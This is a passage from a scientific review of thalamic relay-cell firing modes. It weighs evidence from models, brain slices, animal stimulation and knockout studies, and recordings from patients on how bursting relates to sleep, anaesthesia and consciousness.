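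The slower rhythm, near 6 Hz, begins when the A-type current or inhibition from other cells lowers the voltage. T-type channels then de-inactivate, and the h-current raises the voltage until the cell fires a low-threshold spike. Calcium-activated potassium channels then hyperpolarise the cell, and the cycle repeats. One cycle at 6 Hz lasts 167 ms, close to the recovery time of the T-type channels. The dendritic calcium current that dominates firing in the olive is weaker in relay cells, and Llinás thinks this gives them a wider range of firing patterns. He also describes gamma-band oscillations in their dendrites at more depolarised voltages.

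Relay cells can burst more slowly still, at 0.5 to 4 Hz, but models disagree about whether this requires the h-current. In McCormick and Huguenard's model, a cell without the h-current sank to about −95 mV and stayed there. A small h-current produced a steady rhythm, and a larger one made it faster. When the h-current was too large, the rhythm stopped because the voltage no longer fell far enough to restore the T-type channels. Amarillo and colleagues, however, got a 2.3 Hz rhythm from the T current and leak currents alone. This rhythm survived only in a narrow range of injected currents, from about +2 to −6 pA, but adding the h-current kept the cell oscillating under much stronger hyperpolarisation. The two results are compatible if the silent cell in the earlier model was too hyperpolarised to oscillate without the h-current.

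Both models consist of a single cell with no neighbours, and real relay cells also burst rhythmically in slices when experimenters block their synapses. The evidence that one cell can sustain a rhythm is therefore stronger here than in the olive. However, cat cells burst rhythmically much more readily than guinea pig or rat cells, and McCormick and Huguenard had to lengthen the low-threshold spike in their rodent-based model before it would keep bursting.

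A circuit can also produce a rhythm close to 10 Hz. In the network model of Destexhe and colleagues, relay cells excite cells of the neighbouring reticular nucleus, which inhibit the relay cells. This inhibition de-inactivates the relay cells' T-type channels, so they fire a rebound burst that excites the reticular cells again. The network oscillated at 9 to 11 Hz, and a few spontaneously active relay cells were enough to recruit the rest into the rhythm. We therefore cannot tell from a recording of a 10 Hz rhythm in the thalamus whether single cells or the circuit generated it.

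### How the brain changes the mode

In the living brain, neuromodulators can change a relay cell's voltage, as an experimenter does with an electrode in a slice. Neuromodulators are substances that change how a cell responds to its other inputs, such as acetylcholine, noradrenaline and histamine. All three reduce the leak of potassium ions out of relay cells, so the cells lose less positive charge and depolarise.

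The leak values of Amarillo and colleagues show how large the effect can be. Their model has a potassium leak with a relative size of 10 and a reversal potential of −100 mV, and a sodium leak with a relative size of 3 and a reversal potential of 0 mV. With the other currents left out, the voltage settles at the weighted average:

(10 × (−100) + 3 × 0) / 13 = −77 mV

If a neuromodulator cuts the potassium leak from 10 to 4, the average becomes −400/7 = −57 mV, and the share of T-type channels ready falls from 62% to 1% on the model's h curve.

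McCormick and Huguenard ran the experiment in their full model. With a potassium leak of 7 nS, the cell burst rhythmically. A depolarising pulse of 0.25 nA interrupted the rhythm and caused only one burst, at the start of the pulse. When they mimicked the effect of the three neuromodulators in slices by reducing the leak to 2 nS, the cell settled at −61 mV, and the same pulse produced a steady train of single action potentials.

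Noradrenaline, histamine and serotonin also shift the h-current so that its channels open at voltages 5 to 10 mV higher. In the model, a shift of only 2.5 mV was enough to make a lasting burst rhythm fade. Neuromodulators can therefore stop rhythmic bursting by acting on the h-current as well as on the leak.

Sherman points out that an input must act slowly to switch the firing mode, since the inactivation gates take about 100 ms to open or close. Signals from the retina act only on fast receptors, whose effects last tens of milliseconds. Inputs from the cortex, the brainstem and inhibitory cells in the thalamus also act on slower receptors, whose effects last from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. These inputs supply 90 to 95% of the synapses on a relay cell of the lateral geniculate nucleus. The retina supplies the rest, which carry the visual message, and the other inputs can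 change how the cell relays it.

A relay cell can pass through intermediate states as it changes mode. *Dynamic Analysis of the Conditional Oscillator Underlying Slow Waves in Thalamocortical Neurons* describes experiments in which researchers hyperpolarised relay cells in steps, in slices treated with a drug that stimulates some of the slow receptors. The cells went from a steady depolarised state, sometimes with tonic firing, to slow alternation between a high and a low voltage, then to regular bursting at 1 to 4 Hz, and finally to silence.

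### What each mode does to a signal

In tonic mode, a stronger input depolarises the cell more and makes it fire faster. Sherman describes this relation as fairly linear, which lets the cortex reconstruct the original signal. In burst mode, the input triggers a low-threshold spike, and a stronger input does not make that spike bigger, so the relation between input and output is close to a step. Jahnsen and Llinás saw a sign of this when they injected two-second pulses of different strengths into cells at or below resting potential. The cells began firing at much the same rate whatever the strength of the pulse.

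A burst carries less detail about the strength of the input than tonic firing does, but it has a stronger effect on the cortex. The synapses from relay cells to the cortex weaken with steady use and recover during silence. Tonic firing keeps them weakened, while a burst comes after at least 100 ms of hyperpolarisation and silence, when they have recovered. Sherman and colleagues therefore hypothesised that a burst works as a "wake-up call" that alerts the cortex to a change before the cell switches to tonic mode and relays the details. The stronger effect on the cortex is an experimental finding, but how the brain uses it is more speculative.

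Bursts may also convey more than an alarm signal. Zeldenrust, Chameau and Wadman (2018), in *Spike and burst coding in thalamocortical relay cells*, injected the same randomly varying current into relay cells in rat brain slices and into a model cell, then examined the current that preceded each single action potential or burst. Single action potentials tended to follow rapid fluctuations, while bursts depended on the input added up over a longer time. The features of the current that distinguished these events began up to 300 ms before them.

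A cell's voltage can change how strongly a synapse affects it. Llinás describes a relay cell that received repeated signals from the cortex. At −70 mV, every signal produced a response of the same size, and the cell fired at less than 10 Hz. At −56 mV, the first response was smaller, but the responses grew as the signals came faster, and the cell could follow the signals at high frequencies. Part of the growth came from the sending side of the synapse, and part from channels in the relay cell that open only when it is depolarised.

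A relay cell's present voltage and input are not enough to predict what it will do. Suppose two identical cells are both passing through −60 mV when the same pulse arrives. One was at −85 mV a few milliseconds earlier, and the other has been near −55 mV for a second. The first has most of its T-type channels ready to open, so it fires a burst, while the second has almost none ready and can fire only single action potentials. The cells differ in h, a state variable that depends on the voltage over roughly the last tenth of a second.

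Two variables are enough to produce this behavior. Amarillo and colleagues simplified their model so that only the voltage and h had their own dynamics, while m followed the voltage instantly. The simplified cell moved between rest and rhythmic low-threshold spikes through the same kinds of transition as the full model. Unlike the output of a single static unit, a relay cell's output depends on its recent voltage history as well as its present input.

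## Firing modes in waking, sleep, anaesthesia and coma

The neuromodulators that depolarise relay cells are more plentiful in a waking brain than in deep sleep. This suggests that relay cells fire tonically when an animal is conscious and in bursts when it is not. The 2018 review *Neural Coding With Bursts* describes how the neurophysiologist Mircea Steriade and colleagues went further and proposed that bursting turns the thalamic relay off. If relay cells followed this rule, their firing mode would indicate whether an animal is conscious.

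### Sleep

The best evidence for the rule comes from non-REM sleep, the part of sleep without rapid eye movements, when relay cells take part in two rhythms. Sleep spindles, waves of roughly 10 to 15 Hz that grow and fade within a second or two, arise in the loop between relay and reticular cells that Destexhe and colleagues modelled. In deeper sleep, the whole cortex alternates between active "Up" states and silent "Down" states, each lasting 0.2 to 1 second. A Down state removes much of the relay cells' excitation for long enough to de-inactivate their T-type channels, so the cells are ready to burst when activity returns.

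Relay cells keep firing in sleep. *mPFC spindle cycles organize sparse thalamic activation and recently active CA1 cells* (2020) reports that 40 thalamic cells in rats averaged 10.1 spikes a second in waking and 7.7 in sleep. The cells fired sparsely during spindles, so a regular wave on the scalp does not necessarily mean that every cell bursts on every cycle.

REM sleep also fits the rule if dreaming counts as being conscious. People woken from it usually report a dream, and acetylcholine is plentiful again. *A multi-scale study of thalamic state-dependent responsiveness* (Overwiening, Tesler and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups REM sleep with waking in its model of the thalamus. Non-REM sleep fits the rule less well than it seems to, because people woken from it sometimes report dreams too.

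### Anaesthesia, and waking a monkey with current

Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, recorded 845 neurons in two macaques during waking, non-REM sleep and anaesthesia with either isoflurane or propofol. The neurons were in the central lateral nucleus, a part of the thalamus with wide connections to the frontal and parietal cortex, and in two of the cortical areas it connects to. As the rule predicts, central lateral cells fired more slowly and burst more in sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking. Under anaesthesia, the drop in firing rate was statistically much clearer (p = 0.00003) than the rise in bursting (p = 0.024). In the cortex, only cells in the deep layers both fired more slowly and burst more under anaesthesia.

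The team then tried to reverse the anaesthesia. After at least two hours of stable unconsciousness, they passed pulses of current through 16 contacts in the thalamus while still giving the anaesthetic. When this worked, the monkeys opened their eyes, blinked and reached out with their forelimbs, and the effect mostly ended when the current stopped. Of 226 stimulations at 50 Hz, 55 raised the monkey to 3 or more on the team's arousal scale, with an average of 4.7, while the other 171 averaged 0.8. The effective contacts lay near the centre of the central lateral nucleus. Even there, stimulation at 2, 10 or 200 Hz did not reliably rouse the animals.

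Other laboratories have obtained similar results. In *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* (2021), Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues found that propofol made neurons in macaques alternate between Up and Down states about once a second, and that thalamic stimulation reversed the effect. In *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* (2022), Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues used an 11-point arousal scale. Weak stimulation of the central thalamus raised two anaesthetised macaques from 0 to 3, and strong stimulation raised them to 9. The same currents in the ventrolateral thalamus, which serves movement, left them at 0.

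Redinbaugh and colleagues' results link arousal to activity in the loop between thalamus and cortex, but leave open whether a return to tonic firing in the relay cells restores consciousness. One reason to think it does is that a subset of central lateral cells fires at 40 to 50 Hz in waking monkeys, and stimulation at 50 Hz may work partly by imitating them. During stimulation, however, the team measured firing in the cortex and the coordination between its layers and areas, rather than the relay cells' firing mode.

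Stimulating the thalamus can also impair consciousness, as *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness* (Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues, 2022) discusses. A 2025 review, *Thalamus and consciousness*, describes an awake primate in which stimulating the central lateral nucleus at certain frequencies caused lapses resembling absence seizures, the brief blank spells of some forms of epilepsy. In another experiment, researchers stimulated the nucleus with light. Fast pulses made the animals more alert, and slow ones made them stop what they were doing. Evidently the rhythm imposed on the thalamus matters as well as the amount of activity.

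### Recordings from patients

Few researchers have been able to record single thalamic cells in people who have lost consciousness through brain damage. The largest study, *Thalamic burst and tonic firing selectively indicate patients’ consciousness level and recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), covers 29 patients who had electrodes implanted for deep brain stimulation. Seventeen were in a vegetative state, awake at times but without any sign of awareness, and twelve were minimally conscious, with faint or inconsistent signs. The surgeons stopped the propofol 30 minutes before the recordings, which lasted 10 seconds at each site and yielded 960 neurons from 682 sites. Wang and colleagues counted two or more spikes less than 8 ms apart as a burst.

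In the central lateral and ventral lateral nuclei, the vegetative patients had less burst firing than the minimally conscious patients, although on the simple rule they should have had more. But in the centromedian and parafascicular nuclei, near the middle of the thalamus, their bursts were longer and more variable in length. The rate of tonic firing there did not distinguish the two groups. An earlier study by Magrassi, Zippo and colleagues (2018), *Single unit activities recorded in the thalamus and the overlying parietal cortex*, also found that thalamic firing differed between the two conditions, but it had three patients, only one of whom was minimally conscious. A damaged thalamus may have fewer active cells, so less bursting in vegetative patients need not mean what it would mean in a healthy brain.

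Wang and colleagues combined the features that differed into a "neuronal index" for each region. The index separated the two groups (p < 0.001) and rose with the patients' scores on a standard coma scale. However, the researchers had chosen its weights to predict those same scores, so some correlation was bound to appear. Applying the index to new patients would be a better test.

Tonic firing did correlate with recovery. All 29 patients received stimulation of the centromedian and parafascicular nuclei, and ten recovered consciousness within a year. Before stimulation, those ten had higher tonic firing rates in these nuclei than the other nineteen (p = 0.00016) and more variable intervals between spikes. Both differences remained after Wang and colleagues adjusted for how conscious the patients had been before surgery (p = 0.0014 for tonic firing). However, these p-values are based on treating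 each of the 353 recording sites as a separate observation. The sites came from only 29 people, and sites in the same person are likely to resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if the sites were independent.

For the 17 patients with usable brain scans, Wang and colleagues built a model that predicted recovery from tonic firing, spike variability and the strength of one connection to the prefrontal cortex. Its area under the curve was 0.84, meaning that, given one patient who recovered and one who did not, it would rank them correctly about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The diagnosis alone does nearly as well. Eight of the twelve minimally conscious patients recovered but only two of the seventeen vegetative ones did, which gives an area under the curve of about 0.79 over all 29 patients. Because there was no comparison group without stimulation,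 tonic firing may predict who recovers anyway, rather than who responds to the treatment.

### Bursts in alert animals

Many observations of bursts in awake animals contradict a strict version of the rule. In their review *A mechanism for deviance detection and contextual routing in the thalamus* (2024), Varela, Moreira and colleagues put the average share of spikes that belong to bursts in awake animals at 1 to 2%. Some studies found close to 20% in relay cells that serve higher-order areas of the cortex. In the regions for touch and hearing, the share reached 20 to 30% while the animal was receiving a stimulus.

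These bursts may be useful. Under Sherman's "wake-up call" hypothesis, a burst alerts the cortex to a change, so bursts must occur during waking. *Bursting thalamic responses in awake monkey contribute to visual detection* (2014) gives this some support, reporting that bursts help the animal detect a stimulus and that feedback from the cortex influences how often bursts occur. *Thalamic state controls timing and synchronization of primary somatosensory cortical representations* describes an experiment in awake mice that used light to hyperpolarise the part of the thalamus that relays whisker signals. Touching a whisker then produced more thalamic spikes, because the cells burst more, whereas it should have produced fewer if bursting turns the relay off.

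In 1984, Francis Crick proposed a role for waking bursts. In his "searchlight hypothesis", the reticular nucleus briefly inhibits the relay cells that carry whatever the animal is attending to. The inhibition makes these cells burst, and the burst marks their message to the cortex as important.

Varela and colleagues suggest that bursts mark surprising inputs. Cells in layer 6 of the cortex send fibres back to the thalamus, far more of them than run the other way. They excite some relay cells directly and inhibit others by way of the reticular nucleus. Suppose that active layer 6 cells represent what the cortex expects, for example a touch on one particular whisker. The mechanism would then run as follows:

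1. Relay cells that match the expectation receive excitation, which depolarises them and keeps them in tonic mode.
2. Relay cells that do not match receive inhibition, which de-inactivates their T-type channels.
3. If the expected touch comes, the matching cells relay it in tonic mode.
4. If a different touch comes, it reaches cells that are ready to burst, and the cortex receives a strong signal that something unexpected has happened.

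The wiring roughly fits the proposal. In the visual system, activating layer 6 cells with light excited or inhibited relay cells that responded to nearby parts of the scene, and mostly inhibited those that responded to distant parts. Bursts are also more common when a stimulus is new than after a few repetitions. But in one experiment, increasing layer 6 activity with a drug led to more bursts in relay cells whose stimulus preferences matched those of the cortical cells, which is the opposite of what the proposal predicts. Varela and colleagues think that anaesthesia may have reversed the effect. Their simulation covers only a single relay cell, so the full mechanism is still a hypothesis.

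*Spatial Attention Weakly Modulates Visual Responses in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (2025) describes a direct test of Crick's version in two alert macaques. Bursts made up 1.7% of a relay cell's spikes when the monkeys attended to the part of the scene the cell responded to, and 1.6% when they attended to another part, with no significant difference. This counts against the searchlight for spatial attention in this nucleus. The result is little evidence about surprise, because the experimenters varied where the monkeys attended but not how unexpected the stimulus was.

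Applying the rule to other parts of the thalamus, instead of the visual relay, does not obviously save it. The review *Thalamic contributions to the state and contents of consciousness* (2024) distinguishes "matrix" cells, which help keep the brain awake, from "core" cells, which help maintain what a conscious animal perceives. A rule about whether an animal is conscious might apply only to matrix cells. But some studies have found the most waking bursts in the nuclei tied to higher-order cortex.

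### High-threshold bursts and the alpha rhythm

Some waking bursts come from cells that are not hyperpolarised. When a cat or a person is awake but relaxed, the brain produces the alpha rhythm, at around 10 Hz. *Temporal Framing of Thalamic Relay-Mode Firing by Phasic Inhibition* (2009) reports recordings from 42 relay cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus of freely moving cats during alpha episodes. Fourteen cells fired "high-threshold" bursts, which arise at more depolarised voltages than ordinary low-threshold bursts. These bursts occurred in time with the local rhythm, and each had about three spikes, roughly 11 ms apart. The other 28 cells fired single spikes, and 19 of those cells also fired in time with the rhythm.

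*Cell Type-Specific Arousal-Dependent Modulation of Thalamic Activity in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (2021) reports intracellular recordings from five relay cells in awake mice. The cells averaged −63 mV and 7 spikes a second when the pupils were narrow, a sign of low arousal, and −59 mV and 20 single spikes a second when the pupils widened. Two of the cells fired bursts when the pupils were narrow, but at voltages too depolarised for a low-threshold spike. The first two spikes in these bursts were about 8 ms apart, compared with 3.4 ms in low-threshold bursts.

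This matters for any study that, like the patient study, identifies bursts from spike times alone. A cut-off of 8 ms catches nearly all low-threshold bursts but also a good share of high-threshold ones, so some of the bursts in those patients could belong to a firing mode associated with waking.

*Awake alpha bursting emerges as the dynamic working state* (2026) points out that the standard relay-cell model, with its T-type and h-currents, reproduces sleep rhythms but lacks what it needs to produce the high-threshold bursts seen in waking. An artificial relay cell with only the two classic firing modes would therefore lack a third that living cells use.

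### Rhythmic and occasional bursts

Sleep and waking are easier to tell apart by the pattern of bursts than by whether bursts occur. A relay cell that fires 20 spikes a second, with 1.7% of them in bursts of three, bursts about once every nine seconds, whereas a relay cell in the slow rhythms of deep sleep can burst several times a second, in step with many others. Amarillo and colleagues similarly link periodic bursting to deep sleep and absence seizures, when the whole system synchronises and thinking stops, and single bursts to waking functions they may support, such as detecting a stimulus or focusing attention.

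Rhythm alone does not separate the two, because the high-threshold bursts of relaxed cats are also rhythmic and synchronised. A more defensible rule is that widespread, synchronised low-threshold bursting accompanies a loss of consciousness. A plausible reason is that cells that all burst together cannot send the cortex many different messages. In the relaxed cats, by contrast, two-thirds of the relay cells went on firing single spikes.

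Even this narrower rule is a correlation, and sleep and anaesthesia change many things at once. When acetylcholine falls in non-REM sleep, relay cells hyperpolarise and become ready to burst, but the cortex changes too. The change in the cortex could make consciousness fade, with the bursts as a side effect. The cortex could also impose its slow rhythm on the thalamus, so that the bursts follow from the loss of consciousness. Recordings can show which firing patterns go with which states, and they can disprove a rule, as recordings of bursts during waking did. But finding out whether bursting itself removes consciousness requires an experiment that changes the bursting and leaves the rest of the brain as it was.

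### Whether slice findings carry over to the living brain

Most of what physiologists know about the two modes comes from slices, where a cell receives almost no input until the experimenter injects a current. In a living brain, thousands of active synapses open channels that make the membrane leakier, so a given current changes the voltage less. With a leak conductance of 10 nS, as in the waking relay cells of Overwiening and colleagues, a steady current of 0.1 nA shifts the voltage by 10 mV. If synapses add another 20 nS, the same current shifts it by only 3.3 mV. Synaptic input also makes the voltage fluctuate constantly, so the cell rarely starts from the steady level an experimenter would choose.

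Steriade raised this objection about the cortex. He recorded from inside cortical cells in living animals and found that a cell's firing type, which researchers had used to sort cells into fixed classes, could change with the state of the brain. If a cell that bursts in one state fires single spikes in another, its behaviour in a slice may be a poor guide to what it does in a waking animal.

*T-type calcium channels cause bursts of spikes in motor but not sensory thalamic neurons* (2015) tests the objection in relay cells. The researchers imitated natural synaptic input by adding artificial conductances, whose current depends on the cell's voltage as a real synapse's does. After 800 ms of hyperpolarisation, only 4 of 51 cells from the lateral geniculate nucleus produced any T-type burst. Such bursts were common in these cells when the researchers injected plain currents instead, as most slice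 experiments do, so the usual method had exaggerated how readily the cells burst.

Voltages recorded in awake animals support the same conclusion. On the inactivation curve that Amarillo and colleagues use, about 5% of T-type channels are available to open at −63 mV and 2% at −59 mV, the two averages from the awake mice. The T-type current contributes little in this narrow range, which is far from the −85 mV that produces its full effect in a slice. Simulated networks give a further reason for doubt. In the model of Overwiening and colleagues, the thalamus's response is roughly proportional to sensory input when awake and much less proportional when asleep, but synaptic noise makes both responses more linear and shrinks the difference. The modellers also had to strengthen one of the relay cells' internal currents to make the cells burst in the sleeping network.

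Intrinsic currents still shape what a cell does with its input, and some of the same evidence supports this. In the 2015 experiment, the same kind of artificial input caused bursting in only 8% of visual relay cells, but in 38% of cells from a region that relays touch and 58% of cells from the motor thalamus. The difference must therefore lie largely in the cells. Llinás also notes that physiologists have found both firing modes in living animals. In awake mice, hyperpolarising the thalamus with light increased bursting, as slice work would predict. *Mediodorsal thalamic nucleus mediates resistance to ethanol through Cav3.1 T-type Ca2+ regulation* (2025) reports that in mice without the main T-type channel, cells in one thalamic nucleus no longer burst during non-REM sleep.

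Timofeev, Bazhenov and colleagues (2001), in *Contribution of intrinsic and synaptic factors in the desynchronization of thalamic oscillatory activity*, studied intrinsic and synaptic influences together, in living cats with and without a cortex and in computer models. This is probably the right approach, because a relay cell's channels determine which responses it can produce, and its synaptic input determines which of them occur. If a theory of consciousness requires equivalent dynamics in each unit, an artificial relay cell has to match the real one under realistic input. A unit that only reproduced the textbook response to an injected current might burst far too often once it was connected to a busy network.

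## Mice and patients with calcium channels removed or blocked

Deleting the gene for one ion channel comes closer than any recording to isolating the effects of how a cell fires. The obvious target is Cav3.1, the main T-type calcium channel in relay cells. *Lack of the burst firing of thalamocortical relay neurons and resistance to absence seizures* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2001) describes mice bred without this channel. Their relay cells no longer fired in bursts, but tonic firing was normal. The mice wake, walk and explore, and they can learn to keep pace on a treadmill. So an animal can be awake and active without low-threshold bursts in its relay cells, though bursts might still help it notice a faint or surprising stimulus.

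### Absence seizures

During an absence seizure, electrodes on the scalp pick up large spike-and-wave discharges, about three a second. According to *The Role of T-Type Calcium Channel Genes in Absence Seizures*, a drug that activates slow inhibitory receptors produces these discharges in normal mice, but the thalamus of mice lacking Cav3.1 channels is resistant to them. The relay cells' bursts therefore seem to be involved in a brief loss of consciousness.

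Blocking the channels with a drug, a faster method, gave a different result. The 2020 review *Clinical and experimental insight into pathophysiology, comorbidity and therapy of absence seizures* describes experiments on rats with inherited absence epilepsy. Researchers injected TTA-P2, which blocks all T-type channels, into the ventrobasal nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays touch. The seizures did not change. The same drug greatly reduced them when injected into the reticular nucleus or the part of the cortex where the seizures begin.

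That part of the cortex also contains Cav3.1, so some of the knockout mice's resistance may come from cells outside the thalamus. The mice's brains also developed without the channel, whereas the rats' brains had no time to adjust to the drug. In addition, one kind of seizure is drug-induced and the other is spontaneous.

### Sleep

If relay-cell bursts caused the loss of consciousness in deep sleep, mice without Cav3.1 should have great difficulty sleeping. They do sleep less well. *Thalamic Cav3.1 T-type Ca2+ channel plays a crucial role in stabilizing sleep* (Anderson, Mochizuki and colleagues, 2005) compared eight mice that lacked the channel everywhere, eight that lacked it mainly in the thalamus, and eight that lacked it only in the cortex. In the thalamic group, the deletion took effect only after birth.

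After the lights went out, normal mice took an average of 28 minutes to fall asleep, while mice without the channel in the thalamus took 226 minutes. Over a whole day, the mice without the thalamic channel had 9 hours 54 minutes of non-REM sleep, compared with 11 hours 24 minutes in normal mice, and they woke briefly and often during it. Their REM sleep was normal. Mice without the channel in the cortex took 85 minutes to fall asleep, but their total sleep time was normal.

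The channel therefore helps keep mice asleep, but mice without it can still spend almost ten hours a day in non-REM sleep. However, the genetic method also removed Cav3.1 from parts of the hypothalamus, which helps control sleep.

Anderson and colleagues propose that the Cav3.1 channel silences relay cells as well as making them burst. After they hyperpolarised cells in brain slices for one second, normal cells stopped firing for more than nine seconds, while knockout cells kept firing. The silence disappeared when the team bound the calcium inside the cells or blocked potassium channels, so the calcium that enters through T-type channels probably opens potassium channels that keep the voltage low. Sleeping mice without Cav3.1 may wake because they lack these silent periods, which would have stopped signals from reaching the cortex. Deleting the channel removes both the bursts and the silence,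 so it is hard to say which of them protects sleep.

Studies disagree on whether knockout mice lose the slow "delta" waves of 1 to 4 Hz that mark deep sleep. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2004) found in *Lack of Delta Waves and Sleep Disturbances during Non-Rapid Eye Movement Sleep* that the mice lost these waves in the thalamus. Anderson and colleagues expected less delta activity in the cortex but found moderately more. Both results could be right if circuits outside the thalamus can generate the cortical waves.

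Llinás co-authored a later study of the same kind of mice and drew a stronger conclusion from it, telling the Marine Biological Laboratory that "Cav3.1 is the channel that ultimately supports deep sleep". But that study used ketamine or ethanol to induce unconsciousness, and the mice Anderson and colleagues studied had plenty of non-REM sleep with strong delta waves. The word Anderson and colleagues used, "stabilizing", fits the evidence better.

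### Ethanol

A large dose of ethanol makes a mouse stop moving and responding. In *Mediodorsal thalamic nucleus mediates resistance to ethanol through Cav3.1 T-type Ca2+ regulation*, Latchoumane, Lee and colleagues (2025) put mice on a moving treadmill, injected 3 grams of ethanol per kilogram of body weight and watched them for an hour. They measured how long each mouse walked before first stopping and how much of the hour it spent immobile.

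The study used knockout mice and normal mice in which Cav3.1 was reduced in one part of the thalamus, either the mediodorsal nucleus, which connects to the prefrontal cortex, or the ventrobasal nucleus. For this "knockdown", a virus delivers a short piece of RNA that interferes with the channel's gene. The table gives each difference from control mice in standard deviations, calculated from the study's t-statistics assuming the compared groups were equal in size.

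| Where Cav3.1 was missing or reduced | Mice, including controls | First loss of movement | Total time immobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 18 | 2.0 later (p = 0.002) | 1.8 less (p = 0.001) |
| Mediodorsal nucleus | 29 | 1.1 later (p = 0.006) | 1.0 less (p = 0.013) |
| Ventrobasal nucleus | 10 | 0.6 later (p = 0.34) | 0.4 more (p = 0.55) |

The effects in the first two groups are large. The ventrobasal result is weak evidence that the channel does not matter there, since ten mice are too few to rule out a moderate delay. Loss of movement is also only a proxy for loss of consciousness. The knockout mice were unusually active in an open arena, which might have kept them walking longer, but the mediodorsal knockdown mice were not unusually active.

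Under ethanol, cells in the mediodorsal nucleus of normal mice seem to burst too rarely to keep the animals unconscious. They averaged 0.8 bursts a minute, compared with 5.8 in non-REM sleep. The differences between normal and knockout mice do fit the idea that bursting takes consciousness away. When normal mice stopped moving, 20 of 33 cells fired in bursts, and nearly all cells fired less than in quiet waking. In knockout mice, none of 36 cells burst, and firing stayed near its waking level.

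Latchoumane and colleagues put more weight on the drop in firing. They used light to make mediodorsal cells in normal mice fire 20 times a second, roughly their waking rate. These mice kept walking for longer after the injection (p = 0.013) and spent less time immobile (p = 0.009). Electrical pulses at the same rate also delayed the first loss of movement, while groups of four rapid pulses, given once a second to imitate bursts, had no clear effect. But the mice given the burst-like pattern received only a fifth as many pulses, so either the pattern or the number of pulses could explain the difference.

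Neither explanation fully accounts for the knockout mice. They resisted ethanol but eventually stopped moving, and at that point their mediodorsal cells were neither bursting nor firing significantly more slowly. Ethanol can evidently immobilise a mouse without either change in this nucleus.

### Isoflurane and the central medial nucleus

Results with anaesthetic gases are mixed. Researchers usually test a mouse by putting it on its back. If it doesn't turn over within 30 seconds, it has lost its righting reflex, which they treat as a sign of unconsciousness. Petrenko and colleagues found in 2007 that Cav3.1 knockout mice lost the reflex at normal concentrations of isoflurane, halothane and sevoflurane, but took longer to lose it. The MGI database entry *Phenotypes Associated with This Genotype* adds that the mice stayed anaesthetised for a normal time and recovered normally.

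Timic Stamenic, Feseha and colleagues (2025), in *In vivo silencing of the thalamic CaV3.1 voltage-gated calcium channels*, instead used a virus to reduce the channel in normal adult mice. They targeted the central medial nucleus, which sends fibres to many parts of the cortex, but the virus often spread to neighbouring nuclei in the middle of the thalamus. In slices from treated mice, the treatment cut the T-type current by about 90% and almost abolished rebound bursts, with little effect on tonic firing.

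The six treated mice needed about 10% less isoflurane to lose the righting reflex than the eight controls, and they became anesthetized at the same speed. Reducing the channel in the ventrobasal nucleus made no difference, with nine mice in each group. The 10% effect is small. The team raised the concentration in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so the effect is a single step for a mouse that loses the reflex near 1%.

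Removing Cav3.1 from the middle of the thalamus made mice slightly more sensitive to isoflurane, while removing it from the nearby mediodorsal nucleus made them less sensitive to ethanol. A possible reason is that isoflurane itself inhibits T-type channels at the concentrations used in surgery, so the knockdown may already produce part of the drug's effect. A drug that blocks the channels that generate low-threshold bursts can still produce unconsciousness.

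The 2022 review *Thalamic T-Type Calcium Channels as Targets for Hypnotics and General Anesthetics* reports that isoflurane increases delta activity, a slow rhythm, in the central medial nucleus of normal mice but not of Cav3.1 knockouts. The knockouts still lose the righting reflex, so the loss does not require this increase.

Removing T-type channels may also change more than the bursts. Timic Stamenic and Todorovic (2018) found that blocking the channels in slices of the rat's central medial nucleus also slowed tonic firing (*Cytosolic ATP Relieves Voltage-Dependent Inactivation of T-Type Calcium Channels and Facilitates Excitability*). Latchoumane and colleagues found that knockout cells fired less than normal cells across waking and sleep. A change in behaviour after the deletion could therefore come from weaker tonic firing.

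The effect depends on which T-type channel is missing. Relay cells rely almost entirely on Cav3.1, while reticular cells, which inhibit them, use Cav3.2 and Cav3.3. *Global genetic deletion of CaV3.3 channels facilitates anaesthetic induction* (Feseha, Timic Stamenic and colleagues, 2020) reports that isoflurane anaesthetised mice without Cav3.3 about 15% faster than normal mice, whereas mice without Cav3.1 take longer to anaesthetise.

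### Mice without Cav2.1

Another calcium channel, Cav2.1, or P/Q-type, opens at higher voltages than T-type channels. In *γ-Band deficiency and abnormal thalamocortical activity in P/Q-type channel mutant mice* (Llinás, Choi and colleagues, 2007), mice without this channel fared much worse than Cav3.1 knockouts. Their thalamic cells showed no subthreshold gamma-band oscillation in slices, and gamma-band activity in the living brain fell dramatically. The mice were in persistent "absence status", a continuous absence seizure. Llinás's 2014 review labels the channel inconsistently, but the 2007 paper identifies it clearly.

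The researchers then gave the mice a drug that blocks T-type channels. It had no noticeable effect on normal mice but left the mutants in a coma-like state. Mice can apparently stay awake for a while without working T-type channels, but not if they also lack Cav2.1.

Llinás and colleagues conclude that P/Q-type channels are essential for gamma-band activity and for the cognition they think depends on it. The evidence that gamma-band activity needs these channels is good. In slices from young rats, a toxin that blocks P/Q-type channels also stopped gamma oscillations in cells of the parafascicular nucleus, and these cells had no time to adapt to the block.

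The claim about cognition is much harder to support with these mice, because the deletion affects the whole body. Cav2.1 helps release chemical signals at synapses throughout the nervous system, and mice without it develop severe movement problems and usually die within about a month of birth. Another calcium channel, the N-type, takes over at their synapses, so their cells still communicate. Their relay cells also carry a larger T-type current than normal. When such an animal stops responding, the cause could be the missing gamma activity, the continuous seizure, the altered synapses or the extra T-type current.

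Researchers isolated one of these causes by breeding mice that lacked both Cav2.1 and Cav3.1. These mice had no T-type current in their relay cells and no spike-and-wave discharges, so the seizures depended on Cav3.1. This result does not show how losing gamma activity affects consciousness. To find out, researchers would need to remove the gamma oscillation from chosen cells in an adult animal while preserving the synapses, then test the animal's perception as well as its wakefulness.

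### T-type blockers in people

Doctors have treated absence seizures with ethosuximide for more than sixty years. The drug is usually thought to work by blocking T-type channels, although in some recordings from thalamic cells it acted on sodium and potassium currents instead. Patients who take it remain awake and go to school or work. It can cause drowsiness and disturbed sleep, but because it acts on several currents, it is a poor test of what any one channel does.

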